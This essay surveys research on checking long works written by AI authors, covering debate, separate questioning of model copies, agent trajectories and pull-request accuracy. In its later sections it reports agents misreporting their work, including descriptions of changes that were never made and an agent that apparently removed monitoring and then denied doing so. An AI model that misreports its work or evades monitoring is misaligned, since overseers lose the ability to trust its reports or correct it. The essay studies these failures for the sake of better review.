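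*Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) reports a separate experiment at the University of Hawaii with 24 groups of three. Reviews with meetings took significantly more effort and did not find significantly more faults. This result is weaker than the one from Maryland, where replacing the meeting with reading found more faults. But *Assessing Software Review Meetings* (Porter and Johnson, 1997) reanalyzes the two experiments together and finds many striking similarities and some differences. The slides also cite an industrial case study of 3,000 inspections, in which those without meetings were as effective as those with them.

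In the Hawaii experiment, reviews with meetings were significantly better at removing false alarms than reviews without them, and participants preferred the meetings. In Maryland, too, reading twice produced the most false alarms. This matters because false alarms are common. In the Lucent study, only 13% of the issues that reviewers noted while reading turned out to be real faults, and many of the others concerned coding style. Teams discarded about a quarter of each reviewer's issues at the meetings on average, though the researchers wondered whether larger teams were also discarding some real faults.

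Van Genuchten, Cornelissen and Van Dijk, in *Supporting Inspections with an Electronic Meeting System*, studied 14 inspections at Philips Medical Systems and the software company Baan that used software to support the meeting. These meetings contributed much more to the result than meetings in traditional inspections did. The Maryland and Hawaii results may therefore apply more to the usual kind of inspection meeting than to meetings in general.

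Reading also had limits, since even the best method in the student experiment missed more than half of the known faults. Specific instructions seem to help. *A Family of Empirical Studies* describes another set of experiments, with 48 students and 21 professionals, in which some reviewers followed a procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions. They found more of the faults their procedure targeted than reviewers with a general checklist did, and just as many of the others. The checklist was no better than no guidance. This supports Parnas and Weiss's view that reviewers need a definite task.

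### Absent authors and scattered faults

The case against meetings is fairly strong, but these experiments did not test whether questioning an author helps. In the 1995 student experiment, the people who wrote the requirements documents were absent. McCarthy and colleagues list this among the differences from industrial practice, where the authors would normally attend. The students could discuss a puzzling sentence with one another, but they could not ask its author what it meant.

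The author attended the Lucent code inspections, but a reviewer explained the code aloud, a few lines at a time, while the author listed the faults. In a thesis defense, the equivalent would be an examiner summarizing the thesis while the candidate listed its faults. The 30% gain rate therefore doesn't show what the author's answers contributed, if anything.

It is also unclear how these results apply to global flaws, because none of the meeting experiments counted them separately from local faults. McCarthy and colleagues looked for faults that a meeting is especially likely to catch, but they had no way of classifying such faults in advance. According to the later slides, inspections with meetings found five of 42 faults more often than inspections without meetings did, but only one of those differences was statistically significant, and with so many comparisons it could easily be due to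 chance. This evidence doesn't settle the question for global flaws, because a fault that takes several people to find need not involve several parts of a document.

The Lucent inspections were particularly unsuited to finding global flaws. The compiler had more than 55,000 lines of new code, and an average inspection covered about 300 of them. Reviewers could consult the design documents, but if two pieces of code used opposite sign conventions for an angle, the team that inspected one might never see the other.

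Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, at the University of Strathclyde, came closest to separating the two kinds of fault. In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, they examined the faults that inspectors found hardest to detect. Many were "delocalised", meaning that the information needed to recognize them was spread throughout the software. Such a fault is not quite a global flaw, because the mistake itself may be in a single line, but a reader who sees only that line can't tell that it is wrong.

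The researchers had asked 47 students to inspect Java code. Two of the 20 faults were not found by any student, and both were delocalized. In a second experiment, with 64 students, delocalized faults again proved harder to find. Half of those inspections used a systematic technique, in which students read each piece of code after the pieces it depended on and wrote a short description of what it did. The technique was only slightly better than unguided reading, and the difference was not significant.

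Dunsmore (2002), in *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code*, concluded that teams should combine at least two reading techniques where practical. The experiments mostly tested individual readers and did not compare them with people who could question the programmer. They suggest that reading is weakest on the faults most like global flaws, but questioning may be no better at finding them.

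### Questions that lead to faults

There is some direct evidence that reviewers' questions are useful. *A Metric for Questions and Discussions Identifying Concerns in Software Reviews* (Wakimoto and Morisaki, 2022) gives the example of a reviewer who notices that a function never uses one of the values passed to it, and asks whether this is intentional. The programmer may have forgotten to write the code that uses the value, which would be a fault, or the value may be there only so that the function still works with older versions of the software, which would be fine. Careful reading can reveal the unused value, but if the documents don't explain it, somebody has to ask the programmer.

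Wakimoto and Morisaki cite a study of code reviews in which about half of some 470 questions helped reviewers detect faults. That is a good result for something that takes so little effort. However, this doesn't show how many of those faults the reviewers would have found by reading for longer, and meetings did badly when compared with longer reading.

They also looked at 25 projects at a Japanese company that writes software for devices such as engine controllers. They counted only the questions about possible faults that turned out to be false alarms, because the company had already recorded the questions that found real faults as faults. They tested whether these false alarms predicted how many faults remained for testers to find, relative to the size of the software.

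Projects with more false-alarm questions for their size had more faults left for the testers, but projects where such questions made up a larger share of everything the reviewers raised had fewer. In the study's equation, going from the lowest to the highest observed value raises a project's rate of faults in testing by about 3.3 for the first measure and lowers it by about 2.8 for the second. The two effects nearly cancel, though each is large compared with the actual rates, which ranged from 0.54 to 6.50.

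Even the encouraging half of this result may be weak evidence that questions improve software. Wakimoto and Morisaki looked into the details and learned that reviewers on the better projects had quickly found the few faults there were, which left them time to ask questions.

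## The case that an AI author can be examined more thoroughly than a person

A viva lasts a few hours, and the candidate remembers every question, so they can use an early question to anticipate a later one. Examiners who want to know what the candidate was thinking before writing the fifth chapter have to rely on the candidate's memory.

AI authors are easier to examine than people. A language model's answer depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and on the text it is given. An examiner who has saved both can return the model to an earlier point in its work, make a thousand copies, ask each a different question, and delete them afterward. The question put to one copy need not appear in the text given to the others.

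The text to keep for an AI agent is mostly its trajectory, the step-by-step record of what it read, wrote, ran and abandoned. Trajectories would help with a port like Bun's, where no single instance of Claude wrote all the code. An examiner could use them to reopen the session that produced the faulty package links and ask that instance, which would not have seen any bug report, whether the code handles the link or the color tags first.

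Asking more questions can also reveal knowledge that a model doesn't show until asked. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes tests of Minerva-7B, a small language model, which gave wrong answers to 29 of 125 prompts built around a falsehood. The model often corrected a falsehood when a prompt invited it to, but accepted the same falsehood when the prompt assumed it. In one comparison of two wordings, the model got 16 facts wrong only when the prompt assumed the falsehood, and one fact wrong only with the other wording.

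An AI writing a long plan assumes in each chapter that the earlier ones are right, so it could easily build on an error that it would have corrected if anyone had asked about it. Larger models may do this less, but questioning them takes little effort.

### Pinning down what a word means

The idea of questioning a copy comes from research on debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. By analogy with complexity theory, they argued that two perfect debaters could let a judge with little computing power settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The honest debater wins by narrowing the dispute to a step small enough for the judge to check.

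In 2019, researchers at OpenAI tested debate with people. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who didn't, and one of them defended a wrong answer. The debate often failed to narrow the disagreement to a point the judge could settle, partly because the dishonest debater could use ambiguous words.

For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. When challenged on either count, the debater can list the primes, giving 2, 3 and 5 for the first range and 5 and 7 for the second. Each list is defensible, and the error appears only when someone compares them and notices that 5 is in both.

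Here the opponent could ask what "between" means. In a real problem about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, "the iceberg's displacement" had more reasonable meanings than the debaters had room to sort out. A debater who can see which claim is under attack will choose whichever meaning lets them defend it.

The researchers solved this by letting the honest debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, before the opponent could know where the attack would come. If the copy says "between 5 and 10" leaves out 5, the second count is wrong, because only 7 remains. If the copy says both ranges include 5, the honest debater attacks the step that adds the two counts. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

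An examiner could use the same method without a debate. Suppose an AI wrote the economics thesis whose second and fifth chapters define a recession differently. The examiner could reopen the session at the end of each of those chapters and ask both copies whether there was a recession in a particular year. A human author questioned today would probably give one answer for the whole thesis.

The researchers could not copy their human debaters, so they designed substitutes for copies, such as teams of two in which one partner leaves the room. They had not tested the teams when they published in 2020. They also worried that a dishonest debater might refuse to commit to anything, for instance by insisting that every question is badly framed. Cross-examination also doesn't solve the problem of an argument so long that neither debater can find the flaw.

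### What two separate witnesses can prove

Computer scientists had studied separate questioning long before this. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a far more powerful prover that it doesn't trust. In 1988, Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson added a second prover and barred the two from communicating during the questioning.

*Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, by Babai, Fortnow and Lund, showed that the problems a verifier can check in this way are exactly those in NEXP, a much larger class than researchers had expected. A true claim in NEXP always has a proof, but the proof may be exponentially long, too long for the verifier to read. With only one prover the limit is PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much smaller class. Cross-examination also raises the theoretical power of debate from PSPACE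 to NEXP.

The second prover helps because a single prover can fit each answer to the questions so far. Babai and colleagues contrast this with a table of answers fixed in advance, and they use the second prover to hold the first to such a table. The verifier asks the first prover all of its questions, then asks the second prover one of them, chosen at random.

The second prover sees only one question, so its possible answers form a fixed table. If the claim is false and no table could satisfy the verifier, the first prover has to give at least one answer that differs from the table. The second prover's answer will reveal the difference if the verifier picked that question. With 50 questions, the chance of this is at least 1 in 50 per round, so the provers go undetected through 200 rounds less than 2% of the time.

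Babai and colleagues note that questioning two provers separately still works if the provers talk to each other between rounds, as long as the second can't learn during a round what the verifier has just asked the first. An examiner who questions two copies of an AI therefore doesn't have to keep earlier rounds secret from them.

The rounds have to be separate, though. *Probabilistic Games*, a set of lecture notes from the Swedish university KTH, describes a game that two provers can win at most half the time. If they play it twice in separate rounds, they can win both games at most a quarter of the time. But if the verifier sends the questions for both games together, they can win both 3/8 of the time, because each prover sees both of its questions before answering either. The provers' chance of winning every game still approaches zero as the batch grows, but more slowly than it would in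 separate rounds.

### The test with numbers

A simpler test makes it easier to see what separate questioning can catch. Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz (2014), in *AM with Multiple Merlins*, describe it for logical formulas, but the reasoning also applies to a plan. Suppose an AI has planned a satellite with thousands of quantities, along with a list of constraints that each involve three of them. One might require that the camera's power and the radio's power add up to no more than the supply. Each round has three steps:

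1. The examiner picks a constraint at random and asks copy A for all three values.
2. The examiner picks one of those three quantities at random and asks copy B for its value, without naming the constraint.
3. The author passes if A's values satisfy the constraint and B's value matches A's.

If some set of values satisfies every constraint and both copies know it, they can pass every round. Suppose instead that every possible set of values breaks at least a share *e* of the constraints. Copy B sees only the name of one quantity, so its answers amount to one fixed set of values, which breaks at least that share. So with probability at least *e*, the examiner picks a constraint that B's values break.

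Copy A can't get out of this. If it gives the same three values as B would, they break the constraint. If it changes one of them to satisfy the constraint, B will contradict it whenever the examiner has picked that quantity, which happens at least a third of the time. This gives:

chance of catching the author in one round ≥ e/3

chance of catching the author within k rounds ≥ 1 − (1 − e/3)^k

| Share of constraints that any set of values must break | Chance of a catch in 200 rounds, at least | Rounds needed for a 95% chance |
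|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.5% | 179 |
| 1% | 48.7% | 898 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | about 90,000 |

These guarantees hold no matter how clever the copies are, and even if they agreed on a strategy beforehand, as two copies of the same model in effect have. A person would find 179 rounds exhausting, but an AI could realistically complete 90,000.

The last row is the discouraging one, because a global flaw may break very few constraints. In the camera software, only one convention was wrong. To deal with this, complexity theorists first rewrite the formula so that it is either satisfiable or far from satisfiable, which turns one unavoidable broken constraint into a sizable share of broken ones. Aaronson and colleagues use a version that makes the formula only modestly longer. But the method works only on logical formulas, and there is no comparable way to rewrite a report in English.

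The phrase "every possible set of values" also limits what the test can show. Suppose the plan gives the radio too much power, but a smaller figure would satisfy all the constraints. The copies can both answer with the smaller figure and pass every round. The test therefore shows that a consistent plan exists, but not that the written plan is consistent. It can't show who wrote the plan either, since copies of any model that had studied it might pass.

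### When checking the work directly is better

If the values are written down, the examiner should check the constraints directly instead of questioning the copies. When a fraction *e* of the constraints is broken, a random check finds a broken one with probability *e*, three times the probability that questioning guarantees, and it tests the plan's actual values. If 5% are broken, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 179 rounds of questions. If only one in 10,000 is broken, a computer can check all 10,000 and is certain to find it.

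*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies direct checking to a conference schedule written by a language model. Before talking to the model, the organizer lists every requirement, for example that Lee's keynote must not overlap with Lee's panel. The organizer then draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the records. If there are J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, each check has at least a 1/J chance of exposing it, however the model answers.

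Zhang and colleagues count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of failing when the claim is false. A question that only asks the model for clarification doesn't qualify, though the answer may help the organizer decide where to look next. Many questions in a viva or design review would presumably not meet this standard.

Random checks can take more work than checking everything. To have a 95% chance of finding a single conflict among 100 requirements, the organizer needs 299 random draws, while going through the whole list takes only 100 checks. Random checks make sense when the list is too long to finish, or when a bad schedule would break many requirements.

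Separate questioning is most useful when the full answer is too long to read. Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026) built a working example, described in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*. When a program finds that a logical formula can't be satisfied, it may produce a proof, which can be exponentially longer than the formula. Their verifier asks two provers about the proof instead of reading it.

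They tested it on formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses. The verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than an ordinary proof checker, and its advantage grew rapidly with the size of the formula. But the provers did about 150 times as much work as an ordinary solver. That might suit an examiner with little time and an AI with plenty.

### Objections to separate questioning

Most of what examiners want to know doesn't come as a list of constraints. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) discusses a long legal contract in which each passage is correct only if a person would judge it so. It cites a proof that no interactive proof can efficiently verify every computation that relies on outside answers of this kind. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the verifier has to check them all.

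Chen and colleagues show that a verifier can still check a single AI, without a second copy or an opponent, if the result is robust, meaning that it would stay the same even if a small share of the judgments changed. If the result would hold despite errors in 1% of the judgments, the verifier needs to spot-check on the order of 100 of them, however many there are. A finding that a contract is clearly written is probably robust, but a finding that it has no loophole is not, because a single passage can create one. The reversed angle in the camera software is like such a loophole.

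Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgments more robust by rephrasing a question or taking the majority view of several people. This reduces the judges' mistakes, but one bad passage can still ruin the contract.

Separate questioning also fails if the copies can tell each other what the examiner asked. Provers that can communicate freely are no better for the verifier than a single prover (Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall, 2026, *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage*). The verifier can tolerate a small leak. If A can send B one bit, B can choose between two prepared sets of answers, so the verifier needs a test strict enough that both sets would often fail it. But if the leak can be as long as the question, A can send B the question itself.

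Copies of an AI might communicate through a shared memory or notes in a codebase. Czerner and colleagues point out that a verifier can't check whether two provers are independent, and conclude that protocols relying on this independence offer safety but not security. This seems to mean that they guard against faults but not against an adversary. An examiner who runs the copies on her own computers is better able to check their independence than that verifier, but most people use the strongest models through a company's servers.

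The more serious problem is that copies of an AI share its mistakes. If an AI had designed the camera software and was sincerely wrong about the angles, an examiner could ask a hundred copies which way the camera turns and get the same wrong answer from all of them. The theory's guarantees don't cover this case, because the mistaken belief breaks no constraint on the examiner's list. Somebody has to check the actual modules to find the fault.

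Disagreement between copies is also hard to interpret. In the theory, honest provers always pass, but a real model can give different answers even when nothing is wrong with the work. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives examples of a model appearing to hold different beliefs in similar contexts. In one experiment, a prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. The prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false answers weren't lies.

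Even if honest copies contradicted each other this way in just 1% of rounds, an author with a sound plan would get through 200 rounds without a contradiction only 13% of the time. The examiner would therefore have to count contradictions instead of failing the author at the first one. Over 200 rounds, the sound author would average two contradictions and one whose plan broke 5% of its constraints might average only a little over three, so it would take many more rounds to tell them apart.

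### Experiments with separate sessions

Researchers have begun to compare what a model says in one session with what it does in another. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. It said it would not respond to them, but when a user in a separate session asked for an argument that people should ignore non-Western thinkers, it supplied one.

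One experiment measured this gap with imaginary coins. A model was trained to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias toward heads. It also learned to state the bias for 50 of the coins, but was trained only on flips for the rest.

In separate sessions, the researchers then asked the model for the biases of the second group of coins. The model could produce suitable flips for these coins but described their biases badly. The researchers next used 40 of the 50 coins to reward it for stating biases that predicted its own flips. On the remaining 10, the match between its stated biases and its flips rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match.

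They did something similar with refusals, using rules the model wrote to describe its own behavior. Another model that read these rules predicted the first model's refusals correctly 36% of the time before training and 92% of the time after.

A person couldn't be examined this way, because the test requires one copy to describe a policy while other copies, unaware of the question, apply it repeatedly. Training also narrowed the gap, which is encouraging. But a model that has learned to match its answers across sessions will probably do better on consistency tests even if its work hasn't improved, so examiners might have to treat such training as a kind of coaching. Coaching can also improve the model's behavior. When Pres and colleagues instead trained the model to follow its stated rules, its failure rate on a standard test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%.

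An examiner who wants to ask thousands of questions also needs a way to write them. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that generates follow-up questions from a model's explanation. In the paper's example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction while a Sikh guest hands out flyers, and the model is asked who is giving. Its explanation says that the Jewish guest is giving items, but its answer is the Sikh guest. The program can then ask whether donating items is giving, and the model would have to answer no to be consistent with its first answer.

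At best, 45% of the program's attempts produced a question that could reveal a contradiction, along with the correct expected answer. Another 30% produced no complete question. The remaining 25% produced defective questions, which cause more trouble because a computer can't easily filter them out. Current models would presumably write better questions, since the best version used the older Llama 3.

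Villa and colleagues also warn that a consistent explanation may still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. None of these experiments questioned copies of an AI about a long work it had written. The case for examining AI authors this way therefore depends mostly on theory.

### What a trajectory can answer without any questions

Trajectories are useful even if nobody reopens the session, because they contain notes the AI agent made as it worked. A reviewer can check the agent's reasons against those notes, while human authors often have no such notes from the time they did the work.

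*Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) examines which of a reviewer's questions about a pull request these notes can answer. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, usually with a short description by its author. Pascarella and colleagues had studied 900 review discussions and identified seven things reviewers want to know. Estes and colleagues add four that matter more when an AI wrote the change, and rate how well a trajectory answers each.

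| What the reviewer wants to know | Does the trajectory answer it? | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI made the change, and on what instructions? | Directly | The agent, the model and the prompt |
| What did the author test? | Partly | The checks it ran after the last edit, who wrote them, and the results |
| Does the description match the code? | Partly | Actions to compare with the agent's final message |
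| Why did the author make the change this way? | Partly | The agent's stated reasoning before each edit |
| What surrounding code matters? | Partly | Files it read but did not change, and search results it never opened |
| Was the change necessary? | Partly | Whether it saw a failure before the first edit |
| Would another solution be better? | Partly | Edits it abandoned or reversed |
| What else does the change affect? | Partly | Whether it searched for other uses of the code it edited |
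| Should this be several changes? | Partly | Groups of edits that served different goals |
| Who has the expertise to review it? | Not at all | Nothing relevant |

(The remaining need is a correct understanding of the change, which they address with the same evidence as the reasons for it.)

A "direct" rating means only that the evidence is there, while "partly" means that the reviewer has to interpret it. For example, the agent may have written a passing test itself, and the test may not exercise the change at all. Estes and colleagues would label the agent's reasoning as its own explanation, not as fact, because agents sometimes describe changes they never made.

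The row on what else a change affects is the most relevant to global flaws. If an agent reverses the sign convention in the target module, its trajectory shows whether it ever opened the camera module. If it didn't, and hadn't received that code in some other way, it can't have checked that the two modules still agree. A reviewer could learn this from the record without trusting any of the agent's answers. If the agent did open the camera module, the reviewer learns much less, because the agent could have read the file without noticing the problem.

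Raw trajectories are often too long to read during a review, and seeing more of the record doesn't always help. Estes and colleagues cite work in which automated checkers chose better code changes when they could see the trajectory, but the agent's own reasoning could mislead them. In another study, by Guo and colleagues, checkers that saw the full trajectory did not achieve the best balance between catching incorrect changes and accepting correct ones.

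Estes and colleagues therefore propose a short summary in which each item cites the step it came from. They have not yet tested it on reviewers. They plan to give some reviewers only the changed code, others the raw trajectory, and others the summary, and mainly to measure how often each group approves a wrong change.

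## The case that an AI author's answers are weak evidence

Someone who receives a long plan written by an AI often lacks the records needed to reopen the sessions that produced it. The easiest alternative is to paste the plan into a new session and ask for the reasons behind it. The replies may sound like an author's, but the new session never worked on the plan. Answers from the original session can also mislead, because agents sometimes describe work they didn't do, and models sometimes drop a correct answer when a questioner doubts it.

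### Who is answering

A language model carries nothing over from one session to the next unless someone saves it as text. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compares a coding agent with a newcomer to a software team. A human newcomer learns how the system fits together over weeks, by reading code and talking to colleagues, whereas the agent is a newcomer again each session.

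A new session that has only the finished text is therefore one more reader, but this hardly matters for questions about the artifact. If an examiner asks which way the camera turns when the target module sends 30, a new session can find the two sentences about angles as well as the original session could. It might do better, since it has no memory of intending both modules to count angles to the right. Parnas and Weiss wanted readers like this for their consistency check. The examiner can look up the two sentences, so they are equally good evidence whoever found them.

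When a question asks for a reason, though, the examiner may be unable to tell from the plan that the answer is made up. Suppose the AI made the camera module count to the left because it copied the camera maker's sample code. A new session, asked why, might give the sensible but invented reason that this matches the direction of the camera's motor. That answer could also mislead an engineer into thinking that the convention has to stay as long as the motor does, when nobody ever had a reason for it.

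Omissions raise the same problem. If an economics thesis leaves out a recession, a new session can identify the gap but can't determine whether the author considered that recession and rejected it or forgot it. An examiner would probably want to treat those cases differently.

Naur's compiler story is discouraging because a new session is in the position of the second group of programmers. Those programmers misjudged the design even though they had the documentation and could ask the first group for advice. According to Estes and colleagues, reviewers of code written by people get much of what they need by asking the author or following their company's usual practices. With an AI author, there may be nobody to ask who knows more than the documents contain.

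Having the same weights as the original session may not make a new session good at guessing what the original was thinking. In the coin experiment described earlier, before Pres and colleagues trained their model for consistency, the biases it stated for 40 of the coins had an R² of −0.23 against its own flips. A negative R² means that giving the same average figure for every coin would have been more accurate. The model couldn't describe its own habits, and a new session might have just as much trouble describing the habits that shaped a plan.

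People are not very good at explaining their own choices either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had shoppers pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining the choice. Examiners should also be wary, then, of the reasons a human candidate gives. But a candidate who spent three years on a thesis remembers a lot about the work, such as which datasets turned out to be unusable, while an AI author in a new session has no such memories.

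### Descriptions of work that isn't there

When coding agents open a pull request, they write a description of their work as well as the code, so researchers can compare the two on a large scale. The biggest such study, *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026), examined 23,247 pull requests that five agents had submitted to fairly popular public projects.

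They gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The first part measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. The second measures whether the agent changed the kinds of files it mentions, so a description that mentions new tests loses marks if no test file changed. The third measures whether the wording fits the type of task, such as fixing a bug. The researchers called a pull request highly inconsistent if it scored below 0.61. A description with no marks for file types would always score below that, because the other two parts add up to at most 0.6.

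By this measure, 406 of the pull requests, or 1.7%, were highly inconsistent. The rate ranged by agent from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, which accounted for 234 of the 406.

The true rate could be somewhat higher. When the researchers checked the score against their own reading of 600 pull requests, it had missed 45% of those they judged inconsistent, and 26% of those it flagged were false alarms. If the same error rates held for all 23,247 pull requests, the true rate would be about 2.4%. This is only a rough correction, because the 600 were not a simple random sample. The researchers also counted partly accurate descriptions as accurate in this comparison.

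They then sorted 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions by type. In 45.4% of them, the agent described changes that were absent from the code. In another 22.0%, the agent left out significant changes, and 18.8% were generic or unfinished text. (The 45.4% is a share of these 432 descriptions, so it doesn't mean that agents invent work in almost half of their pull requests.)

Many cases of describing absent work may be fairly harmless, though it sounds like the worst of these faults. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the agent changed any code at all, and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". This suggests that some agents announced a change and never submitted it, which a reviewer would notice at once. Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests (3.4% of Copilot's), compared with 80.0% of the others. Pull requests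 that understate their changes seem more dangerous to merge, because the reviewer sees working code and an honest-looking summary and has no particular reason to look for changes the summary leaves out.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more favorable to the agents. It measured how similar descriptions were to the code changes in wording and meaning, and concluded that agents' descriptions were generally coherent with their code. But a description can be similar to the code and still be wrong, just as "the camera turns left" is very similar to "the camera turns right." When Gong and colleagues used a language model's measure of similarity to detect inconsistent pull requests, only 8% of those it flagged were inconsistent.

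None of these measures would catch a false statement about how two modules interact. An agent could wrongly write that both camera modules count to the right and still get full marks, as long as it changed exactly the files it mentioned. The 1.7% therefore mostly measures crude mismatches, and nobody has counted the subtle ones.

Agents can also give false answers about specific things they have done. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's monitoring and then told the user it hadn't.

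OpenAI has tried to train models to admit misbehavior. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues had GPT-5 Thinking follow its main answer with a separate account of how well it had followed its instructions. They rewarded this confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the main answer, so hiding a fault brought no extra reward. When the model misbehaved in its main answer, it often confessed, and the training made its confessions modestly more honest.

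This is a promising reply to the monitoring case, where the agent presumably knew it had removed the monitor. It helps less with a global flaw, because an AI that sincerely believes both modules count to the right doesn't know there is an error to confess.

### Rules that the code already breaks

Software teams often give coding agents a context file, a text file of instructions that the agent loads at the start of each session. It may list where things are in the codebase and which parts may depend on which. Because the agent relies on this file for its picture of the whole system in a new session, errors in the file could easily end up in its answers.

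Ghimire and Damian checked context files from 3,346 open-source projects against the code, looking at 41,090 statements about where a file or folder was. A program failed to find 5.3% of these locations, but many of the failures were harmless, such as an example path that was never meant to exist. After reading a sample, the researchers estimated that about 2.2% of the statements were wrong. The rate was about 3.5% for the projects' README files, which people read to learn about a project.

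The files did much worse on rules about dependencies, such as "the GUI must not import cmk/base". Ghimire and Damian found 184 rules that a program could check, and tested each against the code as it stood when the rule was written. The program flagged 51 rules as already broken. The researchers reviewed these and confirmed 33, or 18% of the 184. They also reviewed 40 of the rules the program had not flagged and found that it had missed a violation in five, so the true share is probably higher.

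One project's context file had a rule against agents importing a certain library in business code, but that code already imported it in 107 places. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first context file. The rules apparently described an intended architecture, and in some cases the team was gradually removing an old library. Few of the files made this clear.

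If an examiner asks an agent whether any business code imports that library, the agent might search the code and find all 107 places, or it might just repeat the rule against importing it. Repeating the rule is like a viva candidate describing the thesis he meant to write rather than the one he wrote. Ghimire and Damian did not test which of these agents do. An examiner can avoid this problem by asking for a list of the files that import the library, since the agent can't get that from the rule.

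The study is weak evidence about AI authors in particular. People seem to have written most of the broken rules, since 24 of the 33 came from commits (saved changes to the code) with no visible trace of an agent. Files that an agent had helped create were about as accurate about locations as the rest. Among later commits, those by agents broke rules more often than the others (0.29% against 0.16%), but this difference rests on only 14 violations and could easily be chance.

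The study does show that a wrong description of a system's structure can last a long time. The program flagged 51 rules when they were written, and it still flagged 50 of them at the end of the study.

### Explanations that don't predict behavior

One way to test a model's explanation of its own behavior is to see whether it helps someone else predict what the model will do. Pres and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's descriptions of how it handles sensitive requests. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write 400 requests near the border between harmless and harmful. Gemini then predicted whether Llama would refuse each request, once with Llama's description and once without it.

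The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the description provided:

gain = (accuracy with description − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is 1 for a perfect description and 0 for a useless one. Llama's descriptions had a gain of −0.09, so they made the predictions slightly worse. For example, if Gemini were right 60% of the time without help, reading the description would lower this to about 56%.

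Training fixed much of the problem. When Pres and colleagues rewarded Llama for descriptions that matched its behavior, the gain rose to 0.81. In the same example, Gemini would then be right about 92% of the time. The result is impressive because nobody had to write correct descriptions for the model to copy.

During training, though, the model often ended up saying that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. That may have been true by the model's own idea of safety, but it didn't help anyone predict the model's behavior. The researchers prevented this by asking for descriptions in a fixed structure, adding other rewards, and having several AI judges with different ethical views check whether the descriptions matched the behavior, since the judges would disagree about a vague rule. Thesis examiners face a similar problem when a candidate avoids contradiction by saying very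 little.

The researchers also expect the method to miss rare behaviors, because it only rewards descriptions of what the model happens to do during training. They did not test it on requests designed to trick the model. A general policy on refusals is also different from the reason for one decision in the fifth chapter of a report. The model may have made that decision only once, so there is no obvious way to check the reason by watching what the model does next.

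Making a model behave better doesn't make its explanations better. When Pres and colleagues changed Llama's behavior to fit its stated rules, Llama became much safer, but the gain fell to −0.29. They had used Llama to judge whether its own responses fitted the rules, and the rules were vague enough that Gemini interpreted them differently.

Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, so current models may well describe themselves better without special training. But newer models still give inconsistent answers. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked each model to produce something with a certain property, then asked the same model whether the result had that property. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line in a soccer stadium as an example of a concept and listed the example's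 attributes. When asked to check, it answered that the example lacked some of them.

The researchers adjusted the scores so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant perfect agreement. Models averaged 0.89 when they had to produce one valid example and later recognize it, but only 0.60 when they had to produce a list of true examples. A long report is more like the list, since the author has to stand by many statements at once.

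### When consistent answers are wrong

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether a model that agrees with itself is more likely to be right, as an examiner might hope. They used a set of medical errors that physicians had confirmed. For each model and medical concept, they compared the model's consistency with how often it repeated those errors, adjusting for its score on ordinary medical exam questions.

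The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. In the study's equation, going from chance to perfect consistency roughly triples the odds of repeating a mistake. The relation was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but with only ten models it is far from certain. The researchers also warn that the data can't show that consistency causes mistakes, and that the set of mistakes may not represent medicine in general.

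Much of the relation depended on one test, in which a model had to write a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judge that explanation. The omission resembles one that the physicians had flagged in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, where models gave roughly the right advice but left out when to seek urgent care. A model that accepts its own incomplete explanations will look consistent but fail to catch omissions. As the author in a design review, it might say that everything is covered when something is missing.

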